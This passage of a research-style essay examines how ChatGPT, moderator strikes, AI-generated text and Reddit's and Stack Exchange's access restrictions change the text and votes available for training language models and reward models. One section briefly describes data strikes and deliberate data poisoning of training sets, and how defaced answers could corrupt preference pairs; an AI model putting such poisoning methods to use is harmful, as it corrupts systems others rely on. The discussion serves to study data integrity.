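In *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement*, Burtch, Lee and Chen compared the site's activity from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier, which works if the seasonal pattern stays the same from year to year. A later version of their work, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise, estimated a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Two quite different designs therefore give similar estimates of the fall in volume.

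The decline has since become nearly total. By July 2026, Stack Overflow was getting only about 300 new questions a week, by Huxiu's count. The site has very little human discussion of programming tools released this year.

A corpus that contains the site's whole history is much less sensitive to recent events. Stack Overflow had about 58 million posts by early June 2023 and grew by 3% over the following year, gaining 1.8 million posts at roughly 35,000 a week. If the rest of the network followed the same pattern, posts from that year would make up about 0.015% of a mix like the one in *K2-V2*. Even a year of very bad moderation could directly alter only that share of the text, though it could matter more for subjects that were new at the time.

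### Separating ChatGPT from the strike

The data that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used ended days before the Stack Exchange strike and the Reddit blackout, so neither event can explain the 25% fall they estimated. Someone could still wrongly blame departing moderators for a decline that ChatGPT had already started. In the six months before the strike, the number of posts per week was falling by about 800 each week. At that pace, it would have fallen by another 8,000 over the next ten weeks even if every moderator had stayed.

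The decline slowed. The weekly figure fell from around 40,000 just before the strike to 30,000 in May 2024, a drop of about 200 each week. The strike therefore probably didn't cause a second collapse as large as the first, though these figures don't rule out a smaller loss or a loss of quality.

Extending the same comparison past June 2023 wouldn't answer the question. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues decided against it because good language models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics. The mathematics site's moderators also stopped work during the strike, so that site can't serve as an unaffected comparison.

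Even a comparison of sites by their share of strikers would need to account for how well ChatGPT answers each site's questions. On Stack Overflow, the number of posts about a programming language tended to fall more when there was more public code in that language (a correlation of −0.45), presumably because ChatGPT had more to learn from. If strikers were concentrated on sites about popular technologies, a decline caused by ChatGPT would look like an effect of the strike.

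### Who still writes, and how

Moderators affect who contributes by suspending some people and making the site bearable for others. Nobody appears to have measured how a walkout changes the mix of authors, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how ChatGPT changed it on Stack Overflow. They grouped posts by how many posts the author had already written. The percentages below come from their model, which for this analysis compared Stack Overflow with three of the four other sites.

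| Author's earlier posts | Change in number of posts after ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | −8% |
| 1 to 10 | −22% |
| 11 to 100 | −22% |
| More than 100 | −15% |

The losses were therefore smallest among complete newcomers. In the later version of their work, Burtch and colleagues instead found a sharp fall among new users, and the disagreement is unresolved.

The two teams also disagree about quality. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in the votes that posts received in their first five weeks. Burtch and colleagues found that voters downvoted more answers. Both teams used public data, which leaves out most deleted posts. Moderators were deleting ChatGPT answers throughout this period, so the remaining posts may have received better votes than the full set of posts people submitted.

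By contrast, a third study, *Unraveling the Impact*, published in *Information Systems Research*, compared Stack Overflow with the AskProgramming subreddit before and after Stack Overflow banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022. After the ban, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on the subreddit, and they received more upvotes. The style of the questions did not change noticeably, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people posted for the first time.

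The ban came five days after ChatGPT's release, which weakens the comparison. If ChatGPT drew people away from Stack Overflow faster than from the subreddit, the estimated effect of the ban would include some of that difference. The ban's role in the fall in posts is especially doubtful, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute a similar fall to ChatGPT itself. The evidence that the ban changed people's writing is more convincing, because it also includes an analysis of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and an experiment in which 440 people responded to invented scenarios. The experiment suggested that contributors work harder to show their knowledge when a site restricts AI answers. Deletions could still have contributed to the change in writing if moderators removed answers that were shorter or simpler than the rest.

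If the ban improved answers, they should have become shorter and simpler again after 29 May 2023, when the company told moderators to leave most suspected AI answers alone. No one seems to have published a study testing this.

### How much of the text is machine-written?

Gilbert estimates that AI generates around 5% of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and cites volunteer moderation as one reason for the difference. The figures come from different sources and measure different things.

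The Reddit and LinkedIn figures match those on a public page by GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, which lists 4.8% for Reddit and 39.5% for LinkedIn. Gilbert also cites the page for the claim that about 16% of the internet is AI-generated. The page updates daily and has since shown 14.4%, the share GPTZero flagged among nearly three million texts it scanned. The five sites listed are social media and blogging platforms, so this figure does not measure the internet as a whole.

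GPTZero gives no figure for Wikipedia. Gilbert links instead to an October 2024 research summary in Wikipedia's community newspaper, and the 5% probably comes from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They tested 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, using two detectors set to flag no more than 1% each of articles from before March 2022, when AI writing was rare. One detector flagged 156 of the new articles (5.4%) and the other flagged 96 (3.3%). Only 45 (1.5%) were flagged by both.

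After subtracting the expected false alarms, Brooks and colleagues put the share at 4.4% of one month's new articles. They call this a lower bound because the detectors also miss AI text. But most of Wikipedia is older than ChatGPT. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates the influence of language models on existing articles at about 1% in certain categories. A corpus built from the full encyclopedia would therefore contain far less AI text than "5% of Wikipedia" suggests.

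The most relevant estimate of AI writing for pretraining uses pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies many training corpora, including much of the one in *K2-V2*. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 490,000 of its English pages. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing, as did over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate.

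### Does moderation explain the gap?

Suppose people submitted AI text to Reddit as often as GPTZero finds it on LinkedIn. Of every 1,000 posts, 395 would be AI-written. To bring the AI share of the remaining posts down to 4.8%, moderators would have to remove about 365 of those 395, or 92%, even if they removed no human posts. That is more than a third of everything submitted. Removing that much seems unlikely across a whole site, so a large part of the gap must come from people submitting less AI text to Reddit in the first place. The rules may discourage some of them, but there are other plausible reasons.

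One is length. Pangram, another detection company, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* gives the share that Pangram judged fully AI-generated:

| Site | 50 to 250 words (%) | Over 250 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30 | 41 |
| Medium | 28 | 31 |
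| X | 9 | 29 |
| Reddit | 3 | 13 |
| Substack | 12 | 10 |

LinkedIn's share of AI text is ten times Reddit's among short posts but only about three times among long ones, so a single average for each site partly reflects how long its posts are. The people in this sample had chosen to install an AI detector, and Pangram's chief executive thinks they avoid AI text more than most, so other readers may see more of it. Substack's longer posts contain less AI text than Reddit's. That would be odd if volunteer moderation were the main reason the sites differ, because Substack writers publish their own newsletters.

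LinkedIn also encouraged AI writing. Its posting tool included an AI writing assistant for years, and the company removed it from the tool only recently, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) examined 995,629 LinkedIn posts by 420,288 authors and compared each author's more AI-heavy posts with their other posts. AI writing was associated with more engagement, which may have given users another incentive to use it. On Reddit, staff also delete AI spam, so volunteers don't do all of the removals.

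In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied one detector to text published on three sites from January 2022 onward. By October 2024, the share of AI-generated text had risen from 2% to 37% on Medium and from 2% to 39% on Quora. On Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5% by July 2024. Using the same detector removes one source of error, but the researchers compared whole articles on Medium with answers on Quora and comments on Reddit. Pangram found that people use AI much less in Reddit comments than in posts.

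Differences between subreddits fit the moderation theory only loosely. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched nine million longer comments from 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, and counted a comment as machine-written only if the detector classified it that way with at least 99% confidence. They found little AI text overall. The monthly share peaked at 1.3% in r/politics and 6.3% in r/askscience, which has strict standards for answers. La Cava and colleagues suggest that people use AI where they want to give a helpful answer and avoid it where they want to give their own opinion. If so, a subreddit's purpose may affect how much AI text it contains as much as its moderators do.

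They found that the AI share in r/malefashionadvice peaked at 7.7% in July 2023, during the summer when Reddit replaced the subreddit's protesting moderators. The loss of experienced moderators might explain the peak. But Reddit had reopened the subreddit with only certain users allowed to post, so there may have been very few long comments that month, and a handful of AI-written ones could have produced the peak. The AI share in r/askscience also peaked that month. A follow-up should start with the number of comments and the exact date of the takeover.

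There is better evidence that volunteers catch AI text one item at a time. Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of the 45 Wikipedia articles that both detectors had flagged. Most already carried a warning from moderators or bots, for example about missing sources. Eight were advertisements. A moderator deleted one of these, for a country house for sale, after finding that almost all its references were dead links. One user had created five articles on disputed episodes in Albanian history. Volunteers removed them and banned the user for operating several accounts.

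If nobody had deleted these articles, developers would have collected them with the next dump. The warnings on them might not have helped, because converting a page to plain text can remove such notices. Filters for toxic language would miss a politely worded advertisement. Votes are not a reliable substitute either, since La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit received about as much approval as human ones, and occasionally more.

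### The workload on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers are already stretched, even without a strike. The English edition had almost 1,800 administrators in 2011 and now has slightly more than 800, some of them inactive, while the number of regular contributors has stayed near 40,000. It has over seven million articles, or nearly 9,000 per administrator. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (2026), a study of 284 language editions, found that administrator numbers had declined since 2018 in roughly two thirds of the most active editions, though they had been stable or growing in more than half of all the editions studied.

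In *The block log* (2025), Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime Wikipedia volunteer, looked for signs of strain on volunteers in two decades of blocks, which stop people from editing the English Wikipedia. McGrady's summary for Techdirt, *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (2026), attributes much of the recent rise in blocks to bots that block proxies, the services people use to hide their identity. The total of 20 million blocks is therefore a poor measure of human work, and McGrady removed the proxy blocks before studying the rest.

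Vandalism fell from the majority of the remaining blocks to about a quarter, while blocks for advertising and for running multiple accounts rose. Blocks also last longer on average, and administrators increasingly give general reasons such as "disruption". McGrady interprets this as a sign that administrators are overstretched, though they use "disruption" partly because it appears on a menu of ready-made reasons. The log records administrators' actions but not their hours, so it provides only indirect evidence of overwork.

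The change could still affect who writes Wikipedia. Earlier research, as McGrady describes it, found that people who consider a block vague or unfair are more likely to leave or resist than to improve. Administrators may be protecting current articles but driving away future contributors. A developer who downloads the encyclopedia would benefit from the protected articles years before the loss of contributors affected the text.

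The work also depends on very few people. For many years the most active tenth of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. In 2024 their share dropped to 37%, largely because one person changed what they were doing.

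## How access restrictions change which records can be collected

A dispute can change what a model learns even if everyone keeps writing, voting and moderating as before, because the site's owner can change who may copy the records. Between November 2026 and March 2027, Reddit plans to close several of the ways outsiders read the site, while companies that have signed agreements with it keep their access.

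### Five routes to a copy

The records developers can collect from a community depend on whether they license them from the owner, use the API, download a data dump, crawl web pages, or rely on an archive that someone else maintains.

| Route | Text | Votes | Removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Current posts and comments | Probably current scores, though the contracts are mostly secret | Depends on the contract |
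| API | Current posts and comments | Current scores | Usually a placeholder such as "[removed]"; a moderator's bot can see more |
| Data dump | All public posts up to the release date | On Stack Exchange, each vote with its date but not the voter's name | Deleted posts are missing, but closed questions carry a label |
| Web crawl | Whatever the page showed that day | The score, if the page shows it and the developer keeps it | A gap or a placeholder |
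| Third-party archive | Sometimes includes posts that moderators later removed | The score when the archive made its copy | Visible if the archive made both an early and a late copy |

Stack Exchange's dumps include vote dates, which makes them unusually useful for studying a walkout. Suppose one answer received 40 upvotes before the June 2023 strike and 3 afterwards, while a second answer to the same question received 10 before and 12 afterwards. The first answer leads 43 to 22 overall, so an ordinary preference pair marks it as better, but the second leads 12 to 3 among the later votes. A researcher could count how often the order reverses like this, but could not tell whether the later voters were different people.

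An archive that saves comments within seconds of posting keeps text that a moderator removes an hour later, but it records scores that are still close to 1. If it waits a month, the scores have settled, but the removed comments are gone. A developer who wants both the removed comments and the settled scores has to copy every comment twice.

### Reddit's timetable

Reddit announced most of the closures on 30 September 2026, in one post for moderators and another for developers. The dates below come mainly from *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026).

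| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Old Reddit, the site's classic text-heavy design, requires a login |
| 31 October 2026 | Reddit stops accepting requests for new API access |
| 13 November 2026 | RSS feeds end |
| 12 January 2027 | Unregistered apps start to lose API access |
| March 2027 | All remaining public API access ends |

RSS is a format that lets a program check a page for new items without logging in. News-reader apps use it to follow a subreddit, and scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) can use it just as easily. The January deadline does not apply to people who have responded to Reddit's messages, according to its post for developers. The March deadline is a change of policy, since Reddit had told developers in August that it would "continue to support limited public API access".

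On 29 October Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would also become mainly logged-in, beginning with tests in selected countries outside the United States. In the third quarter, 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million average daily visitors (59%) were logged out, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. Huffman wants logged-out visitors to still see the front page and any post they reach through a shared link or search result. A crawler that already had a list of addresses might therefore still reach individual posts, but it would have more trouble finding new ones.

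The login plan could also change the votes, because only people with accounts can vote. If a tenth of the logged-out visitors signed in, Reddit would gain about 7.7 million daily logged-in users, an increase of 14%. These users might rarely vote, but if they did vote and their tastes differed from those of existing users, scores would shift even if nobody left.

### Why Reddit is closing access

Reddit says it is ending RSS because of scraping. Huffman gave scraping as a reason for the login plan too, along with advertising and a better experience for users, because Reddit can tailor posts and ads more closely to people who are logged in. Heer (2026) commented in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* that two of the three reasons seemed believable.

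Rijo (2026) reports in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the third quarter. People who log in and use the app account for over 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Search engines are sending fewer visitors, and Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Reddit therefore has a strong advertising motive to turn its remaining visitors into account holders.

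Critics have doubted the argument about scraping. In July, Cole K (2026) asked in *So Reddit has decided that plain HTML is unsafe* why Reddit required a login for Old Reddit but left the newer design open. The October plan partly answers this because it would restrict the newer design too. Jeff Johnson, a software developer quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, pointed out that Reddit already limited how often a program could fetch its feeds and could have tightened the limit. But a stricter limit might not have stopped a large scraper, which can spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses, and it would quickly have affected an ordinary reader who follows fifty subreddits.

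### Alerts and bots

The closures may also reduce moderation. *Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some moderators learn about new posts from RSS, and that one complained of having no other way to do so. Reddit recommends an app that sends alerts to Discord or Slack, two chat services. Reddit offers no replacement for feeds from communities that a person does not moderate.

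Johnson runs a very small subreddit that provides support for a software product. He objected to using a competing social network to follow Reddit, and said he would leave on 13 November and have to shut the subreddit down. Here a restriction on copying would lead to a moderator's departure, whereas usually the departure comes first. This is a single case, and Johnson wrote before the deadline, so his statement doesn't show whether he left.

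Bots may matter more, because they performed most of the moderation actions that Li and colleagues studied. AutoModerator runs on Reddit's own systems and does not need the API, but bots that moderators wrote themselves generally do. Moderators now have to move these bots to Devvit, Reddit's platform for apps, which can mean rewriting years of Python code. Over 14,000 apps and bots have registered to move. Reddit pays $1,000 for each eligible app that completes the move, from a $1 million fund that can cover 1,000 apps, about 7% of those registered.

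If a bot's developer has left, there may be nobody to move it. Anything it used to remove could then stay up from March 2027, even if the subreddit's human moderators had not changed. Researchers would therefore be wrong to treat every rise in spam that spring as evidence of a moderator walkout.

### What AI companies pay

MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit will keep its existing agreements when it closes public access. Reddit signed licensing deals with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI that May. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) values them at hundreds of millions of dollars. The Google deal is worth roughly $60 million a year.

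Reddit reports data licensing under "other revenue", which came to $48 million in the third quarter of 2026. This was 35% more than a year earlier and about 5% of total revenue. Over the last four quarters, Reddit took in about $3.09 billion, of which $2.92 billion came from advertising, leaving roughly $165 million in other revenue. Reddit earned at most this amount from licences, because the category also includes products such as paid subscriptions.

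Reddit's shares fell 21% on 31 July, the day after it published results without announcing the new data deal investors had hoped for. Huffman called licensing "an expanding marketplace" but would not comment on negotiations. The company also wants AI products to name Reddit as the source of an answer and send readers to the site.

That aim has strained its relationship with Google. Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the deal because Google's AI answers reduce the number of people who click through. If the deal ended and Google, one of the largest AI developers, lost access, it would have to rely on the Reddit text it already held. Changes in Reddit's moderation might then affect OpenAI's models but not Google's.

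Stack Overflow made similar agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI on 6 May 2024. It did not announce a price for either. The dispute over the OpenAI deal began the same week.

### The deletion protest of May 2024

Some Stack Overflow users responded to the OpenAI announcement by trying to withdraw their answers. One developer, Ben, described the attempt on Mastodon, and Ars Technica reported it that week. Stack Overflow would not let Ben delete popular, accepted answers, saying this would take knowledge away from the community, so Ben replaced the highest-rated ones with a protest message. Within an hour, moderators had restored the text and suspended Ben for seven days. Other users who deleted or defaced their answers were also suspended.

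The volunteers were thus protecting the record that the company had just licensed. Their reasons were practical. A protest message does not help a programmer looking for an answer, and moderators treat destroying good posts as vandalism whatever the motive.

Votes stay with a post when its text changes, so defacing a popular answer can distort preference data. Suppose one answer has 300 upvotes and another has 20. If a developer collects the thread while the first answer contains a protest message, the resulting pair ranks the message above a working solution. Restoring the text within an hour makes this unlikely, but defaced answers could stay up for weeks on a site whose moderators had stopped work.

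Deleting a post also does little to remove existing copies. By May 2024, an answer posted in early 2015 had appeared in more than thirty of Stack Exchange's quarterly dumps. Its Creative Commons licence cannot be revoked, so anyone with a copy can keep using it if they follow the terms. Deleting the answer from the web would not change models already trained on it, and keeping it out of future training would require every developer with a copy to delete it.

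Mass deletion might still affect later collections. A developer who uses only the newest dump would miss the deleted answers. This would hurt newcomers and any researchers who respect deletions, while the companies that provoked the protest would probably have older copies.

Reddit's public content policy requires licensees to respect users' decisions to delete posts. This gives people who delete their comments somewhat more control over licensed copies than over an archive that someone downloaded years ago, but it does not require a company to retrain a model already trained on those comments.

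### Who still has a current record

Researchers without a licence have relied heavily on Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner started in 2015. It eventually held most of Reddit's public posts and comments. Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access in May 2023, weeks before the blackout, and later restored it for moderators only. Arctic Shift, a volunteer project, continued collecting and publishing newer data.

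An archive's end date can determine whether a dispute appears in a corpus at all. The Allen Institute for AI took the Reddit portion of its open corpus, Dolma, from Pushshift, and that portion ends in March 2023. It therefore contains nothing from the blackout, from r/DIY after the moderators loosened its rules, or from r/malefashionadvice after Reddit took it over.

Reddit has made newer archives harder to build. In mid-2024 it changed its robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, to exclude crawlers that had no agreement with the company. Common Crawl follows robots.txt files. In August 2025 Reddit said it would also block the Internet Archive. The login plan is aimed at crawlers that ignore Reddit's rules, and it will make little difference to those that obey them, because Reddit had already shut them out.

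Some companies have apparently got around the restrictions. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms, alleging that they had taken Reddit's text from Google's search results. If the allegation is true, companies willing to accept the legal risk can still get fairly current data without a licence. University researchers usually can't do this, because their ethics boards and publishers expect them to follow a site's terms.

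Access restrictions are widening the gap between what different groups can see. If a large moderation team walks out in the summer of 2027, OpenAI could have the new posts and scores almost immediately, assuming its licence is still in force. An academic whose archive ends in March 2027 would have none of them. The academic could still train a reward model on some of the old votes and find that it worked well on others, but this would not show whether the new votes had become less reliable.

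Studies of past changes will also have limited data. Reddit's limit on moderating several large communities took effect on 31 March 2026, so researchers who use the public API will have about a year of posts from after it. That is long enough to detect a sudden rise in spam, but it may be too short to find out whether experienced contributors gradually left.

The gap in available records is narrower for Stack Exchange. Volunteers republish its data dumps, and their copy from the end of December 2025 includes more than two years of posts from after the moderators' strike. Anyone studying the strike can therefore get both the text and the dated votes. Archives such as Arctic Shift provide posts and scores from Reddit's 2023 protest, but not the dates of individual votes, because Reddit does not publish them.

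### Whether developers collect the smaller sites

When volunteers move to a new site, their posts there enter a training corpus only if developers collect them. Published source lists suggest that few developers seek out the smaller sites. Kandpal and colleagues did not list Lemmy or Codidact as a source for their open corpus, and *WorldPM* did not list either as a source of votes. A developer who wants millions of preference pairs has little reason to write software for a site with a few thousand active members.

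Small sites can still get into a corpus through a general web crawl. Each Lemmy server has its own crawler rules, so one server may allow a crawler that another blocks. Blocking is less effective on Lemmy than on Reddit because Lemmy servers send one another copies of posts. If a server in Germany blocks a crawler, the crawler may still be able to collect the same discussion from a server in Canada that has subscribers to the community.

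The copying could give a Lemmy post more weight than a Reddit post. The *K2-V2* recipe favours pages with many copies, so a popular discussion on 150 Lemmy servers might count eight times, even though the servers copy posts automatically. The effect would depend on whether the software recognised the pages as copies, since each server adds its own menus and may show a different number of comments.

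Lemmy also publishes a log of moderators' actions, which Reddit keeps private. A researcher could use it to see who removed a post and when, but a pretraining crawl that saves only the discussion pages would not collect the log.

Text is hardest to recover when people move to Discord, where the moderators of r/malefashionadvice sent some of their members. Reading conversations there normally requires an account and often an invitation, so ordinary web crawlers cannot collect them. If an experienced member answers the same questions on Discord instead of Reddit, those answers are missing from any corpus built from the public web.

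Common Crawl publishes an index of the pages it has saved, so anyone can check whether it includes pages from a particular Lemmy server or from Codidact. Nobody appears to have published such a check for the sites that took in volunteers after the disputes of 2023. It could show which communities had dropped out of the crawl entirely, but not which pages a developer kept after filtering.

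## Whether the changes reach the finished model

A dispute can alter a community's votes and text without noticeably changing the models trained on them. Nobody appears to have traced the effects of a moderators' walkout to a finished model. The argument that there is an effect relies mainly on simulations of users withdrawing their data. There is reason to doubt it, because few of the labels developers now train on come from community votes, and even fewer come from votes cast after a dispute.

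### Data strikes

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines its title term as the power people have over an organisation because its technology depends on data they produce. People can use this power by going on a data strike, which means withholding or deleting their data. The paper's examples include moderators who closed their subreddits. Three of the researchers also worked on the study of Reddit's moderator logs.

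A moderators' walkout only partly fits this definition. A blackout withholds text, but leaving a subreddit open without moderators lets bad text pile up. That is closer to what Vincent and colleagues call data poisoning, in which people contribute harmful data on purpose. They cite experiments in which poisoning less than 1%, or 3%, of a training set meaningfully changed a classifier. Attackers in such experiments design their examples to do damage, so ordinary spam is probably much less harmful per post.

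The best-known simulations of data strikes concern film recommendations. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) used ratings from the MovieLens website. They picked strikers at random, deleted all their ratings and retrained the recommender. They then checked how many of the films each person had rated at least four stars appeared near the top of that person's list. Strikers could still use the system, but it could only rank films for them by average rating.

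With a million ratings from 6,040 people, the full system found 77.4% of the well-liked films. A single list shown to everyone, ordered by average rating, found 1.4 percentage points fewer. The researchers treated this gap as the benefit of personalisation. A strike by 30% of users removed 50.2% of that benefit. In a dataset with 20 million ratings, a strike by the same percentage of users removed 37.0% of the benefit.

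Much of that loss fell on the strikers, who no longer got personal recommendations. Everyone else lost 25.4% of the benefit in the smaller dataset and only 4.2% in the larger one. Their loss is the better guide to how a walkout might affect a reward model, which usually gives the same score whoever is asking. The small loss in the larger dataset suggests that a large dataset can lose many contributors with little harm, because the people who remain have mostly expressed the same preferences as those who left.

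*Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage" Against Technology Companies?* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) found similar diminishing returns in a task closer to moderation. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments using 160,000 labelled examples from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Training on a random fifth of the data gave at least 80% of the improvement that the full set gave over a 1% sample. But the researchers removed comments at random, and people who leave over a dispute are not a random sample of contributors.

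### Why some departures matter more

The film simulations also covered strikes by half the members of groups with something in common. When half of the most active tenth of raters went on strike, the harm to everyone else was 1.84 times what Vincent and colleagues expected from a random group with the same number of ratings. The most active users' ratings were therefore more valuable individually, as well as more numerous. But a strike by half of the comedy fans did only 0.7 times the expected harm.

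Strikes by specialists mostly affected people who shared their tastes. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the system found 0.24% fewer well-liked films for the remaining horror fans and 0.03% fewer for everyone else. This is probably because other people's ratings can't easily replace those of a group with unusual tastes, though one measure of correlation supported this explanation and another did not.

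A loss of 0.24% is tiny, but the pattern could matter on a question-and-answer site. If the few people who understand an obscure database stop answering and voting, a model trained on later data might get worse at questions about that database. Its average score across all subjects might hardly move, so a developer who checked only the average would miss the change.

### Where preference pairs come from in 2026

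Votes are only one of several sources of preference labels. A table in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 164,062 preference pairs used to train reward models at Alibaba. It groups them by subject and shows two sources separately.

| Source or subject | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, labelled by human annotators | 36,255 | 22% |
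| Other general conversation | 46,104 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 27,713 | 17% |
| Safety | 16,080 | 10% |
| Following instructions | 12,000 | 7% |
| LitBench, labelled by Reddit upvotes | 12,000 | 7% |
| Code | 8,000 | 5% |
| General knowledge | 5,910 | 4% |

LitBench is the only source identified as using upvotes, and all its stories come from the subreddit r/WritingPrompts. If that subreddit's voters changed, up to 7% of the pairs could be affected. A dispute on Stack Exchange or in another subreddit would not affect these vote-based labels.

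*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses training pairs from four public collections and describes none of them as using community votes. In one, professional annotators compared responses. Another pairs correct steps in mathematical solutions with wrong ones, and a third pairs working programs with copies that contain deliberate bugs. The fourth is a large mixed collection whose creators combined automatic filtering with human checks. Developers don't need people to vote on answers that a computer can check, as in much of mathematics and programming.

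Chen and colleagues also had a large language model judge every pair, and discarded the pairs where its judgment differed from the original label. That left about 109,000 pairs, and they used roughly half of them. A filter like this would probably remove some of the labels that a walkout had reversed, but it could also remove labels that only a specialist would recognize as correct.

AI judges can partly replace voters. In tests by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the text with more upvotes in LitBench pairs 76% of the time. Their own best reward model, trained on LitBench pairs, did so 75% of the time. GPT-5 may have learned to do this partly from Reddit's text, so the result doesn't show that an AI judge could have learned it without the community.

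AI judges' labels may also be closer to those of non-specialists than to those of experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested three AI judges on comparisons that both crowdworkers and screened experts had labelled. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Replacing a community's experts with AI judges could therefore shift the labels in much the same way as the experts' departure.

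These are only two research papers, and companies rarely publish such tables for their commercial models. Some training data still relies on votes, including the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs in *WorldPM*. But a developer who no longer trusts a community's votes has many alternatives, particularly for subjects where answers can be checked.

### A dilution calculation

The share of all pairs that a dispute changes is the product of three numbers:

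changed share = v × a × r

The share of all pairs that the dispute changes is v × a × r, where v is the share of pairs that come from votes, a is the share of those pairs that postdate the dispute, and r is the share of those later pairs whose labels the dispute reverses. Suppose there are a million pairs, with v = 20%, a = 10% and r = 5%. Then 200,000 pairs come from votes, 20,000 of those postdate the dispute, and the dispute reverses the labels of 1,000, or 0.1% of the total.

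All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the dispute affected every community that supplied votes, so the result is too high for a dispute on one site. With the 12,000 LitBench pairs in the table above and the same values for a and r, only 60 of the 164,062 pairs would change.

The answer is very different in a narrow field where nearly all the pairs come from one community:

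| Case | Pairs from votes (v) | Postdate the dispute (a) | Labels reversed (r) | All pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.1% |
| One narrow field | 95% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Narrow field, new subject | 95% | 100% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Narrow field, new subject, more reversals | 95% | 100% | 20% | 19% |

A subject's age matters more here than how narrow it is. A developer with an old copy of Stack Exchange has years of votes on long-established programming languages, but every vote on a tool released after the dispute comes from the community as it is now.

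Only the pairs in the narrow field change this much. If the field supplies one pair in a thousand, a 19% change within it affects about 0.02% of the whole set. A reward model may also apply to the new subject what it has learned elsewhere, such as a preference for code that runs. The table therefore shows the change in the training data, not in the model's answers.

### How much depends on who judges

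The reversal rate r is the hardest input to estimate. Jha's study offers a rough guide. It used a dataset called MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged which of two chatbot responses was better. Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups still chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these, and they differed in some way in 23.6%, for example because one group called a tie.

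In a second dataset, the opposite-winner rate was 8.5%. These figures leave out comparisons on which a group was split. When Jha included those comparisons, the rate in MultiPref ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how ties were broken. A walkout replaces only some of a site's experts, so a reversal rate of 5% is a plausible guess. But paid annotators who read two responses side by side differ from forum users, who vote on whatever they happen to see.

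The disagreements largely cancelled out when Jha used the labels to rank chatbots, and both groups' labels put the same six models in the same order. This was partly luck, because Jha calculated that a similar change of annotators would have an 86% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten. Jha suspects that the choice of annotators also matters when training a reward model, which uses the individual labels rather than the final ranking, but the study did not train one to find out.

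### How a reward model reacts to wrong labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well reward models tolerate labeling errors by randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so changing 0.1% or even 4.8% of the pairs would be very hard to notice by this measure. The original labels were also far from perfect. When Wu asked 50 people to judge pairs from the same dataset, they agreed with the labels just 56% of the time.

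The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses was more sensitive. It halved when Wu reversed about 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The Bradley–Terry model should produce a smaller gap when labels become less reliable, which explains part of the drop. Suppose people prefer one response with 95% probability, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9. If 16% of the labels are then reversed at random, that response wins in only about 81% of the training examples (0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16). The gap that best fits the labels falls to 1.4, but the same response still scores higher.

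*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also found a gradual decline. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were random. A random label is right about half the time, so only around a quarter of the labels were reversed, which makes this experiment's 50% noise level much milder than Wu's.

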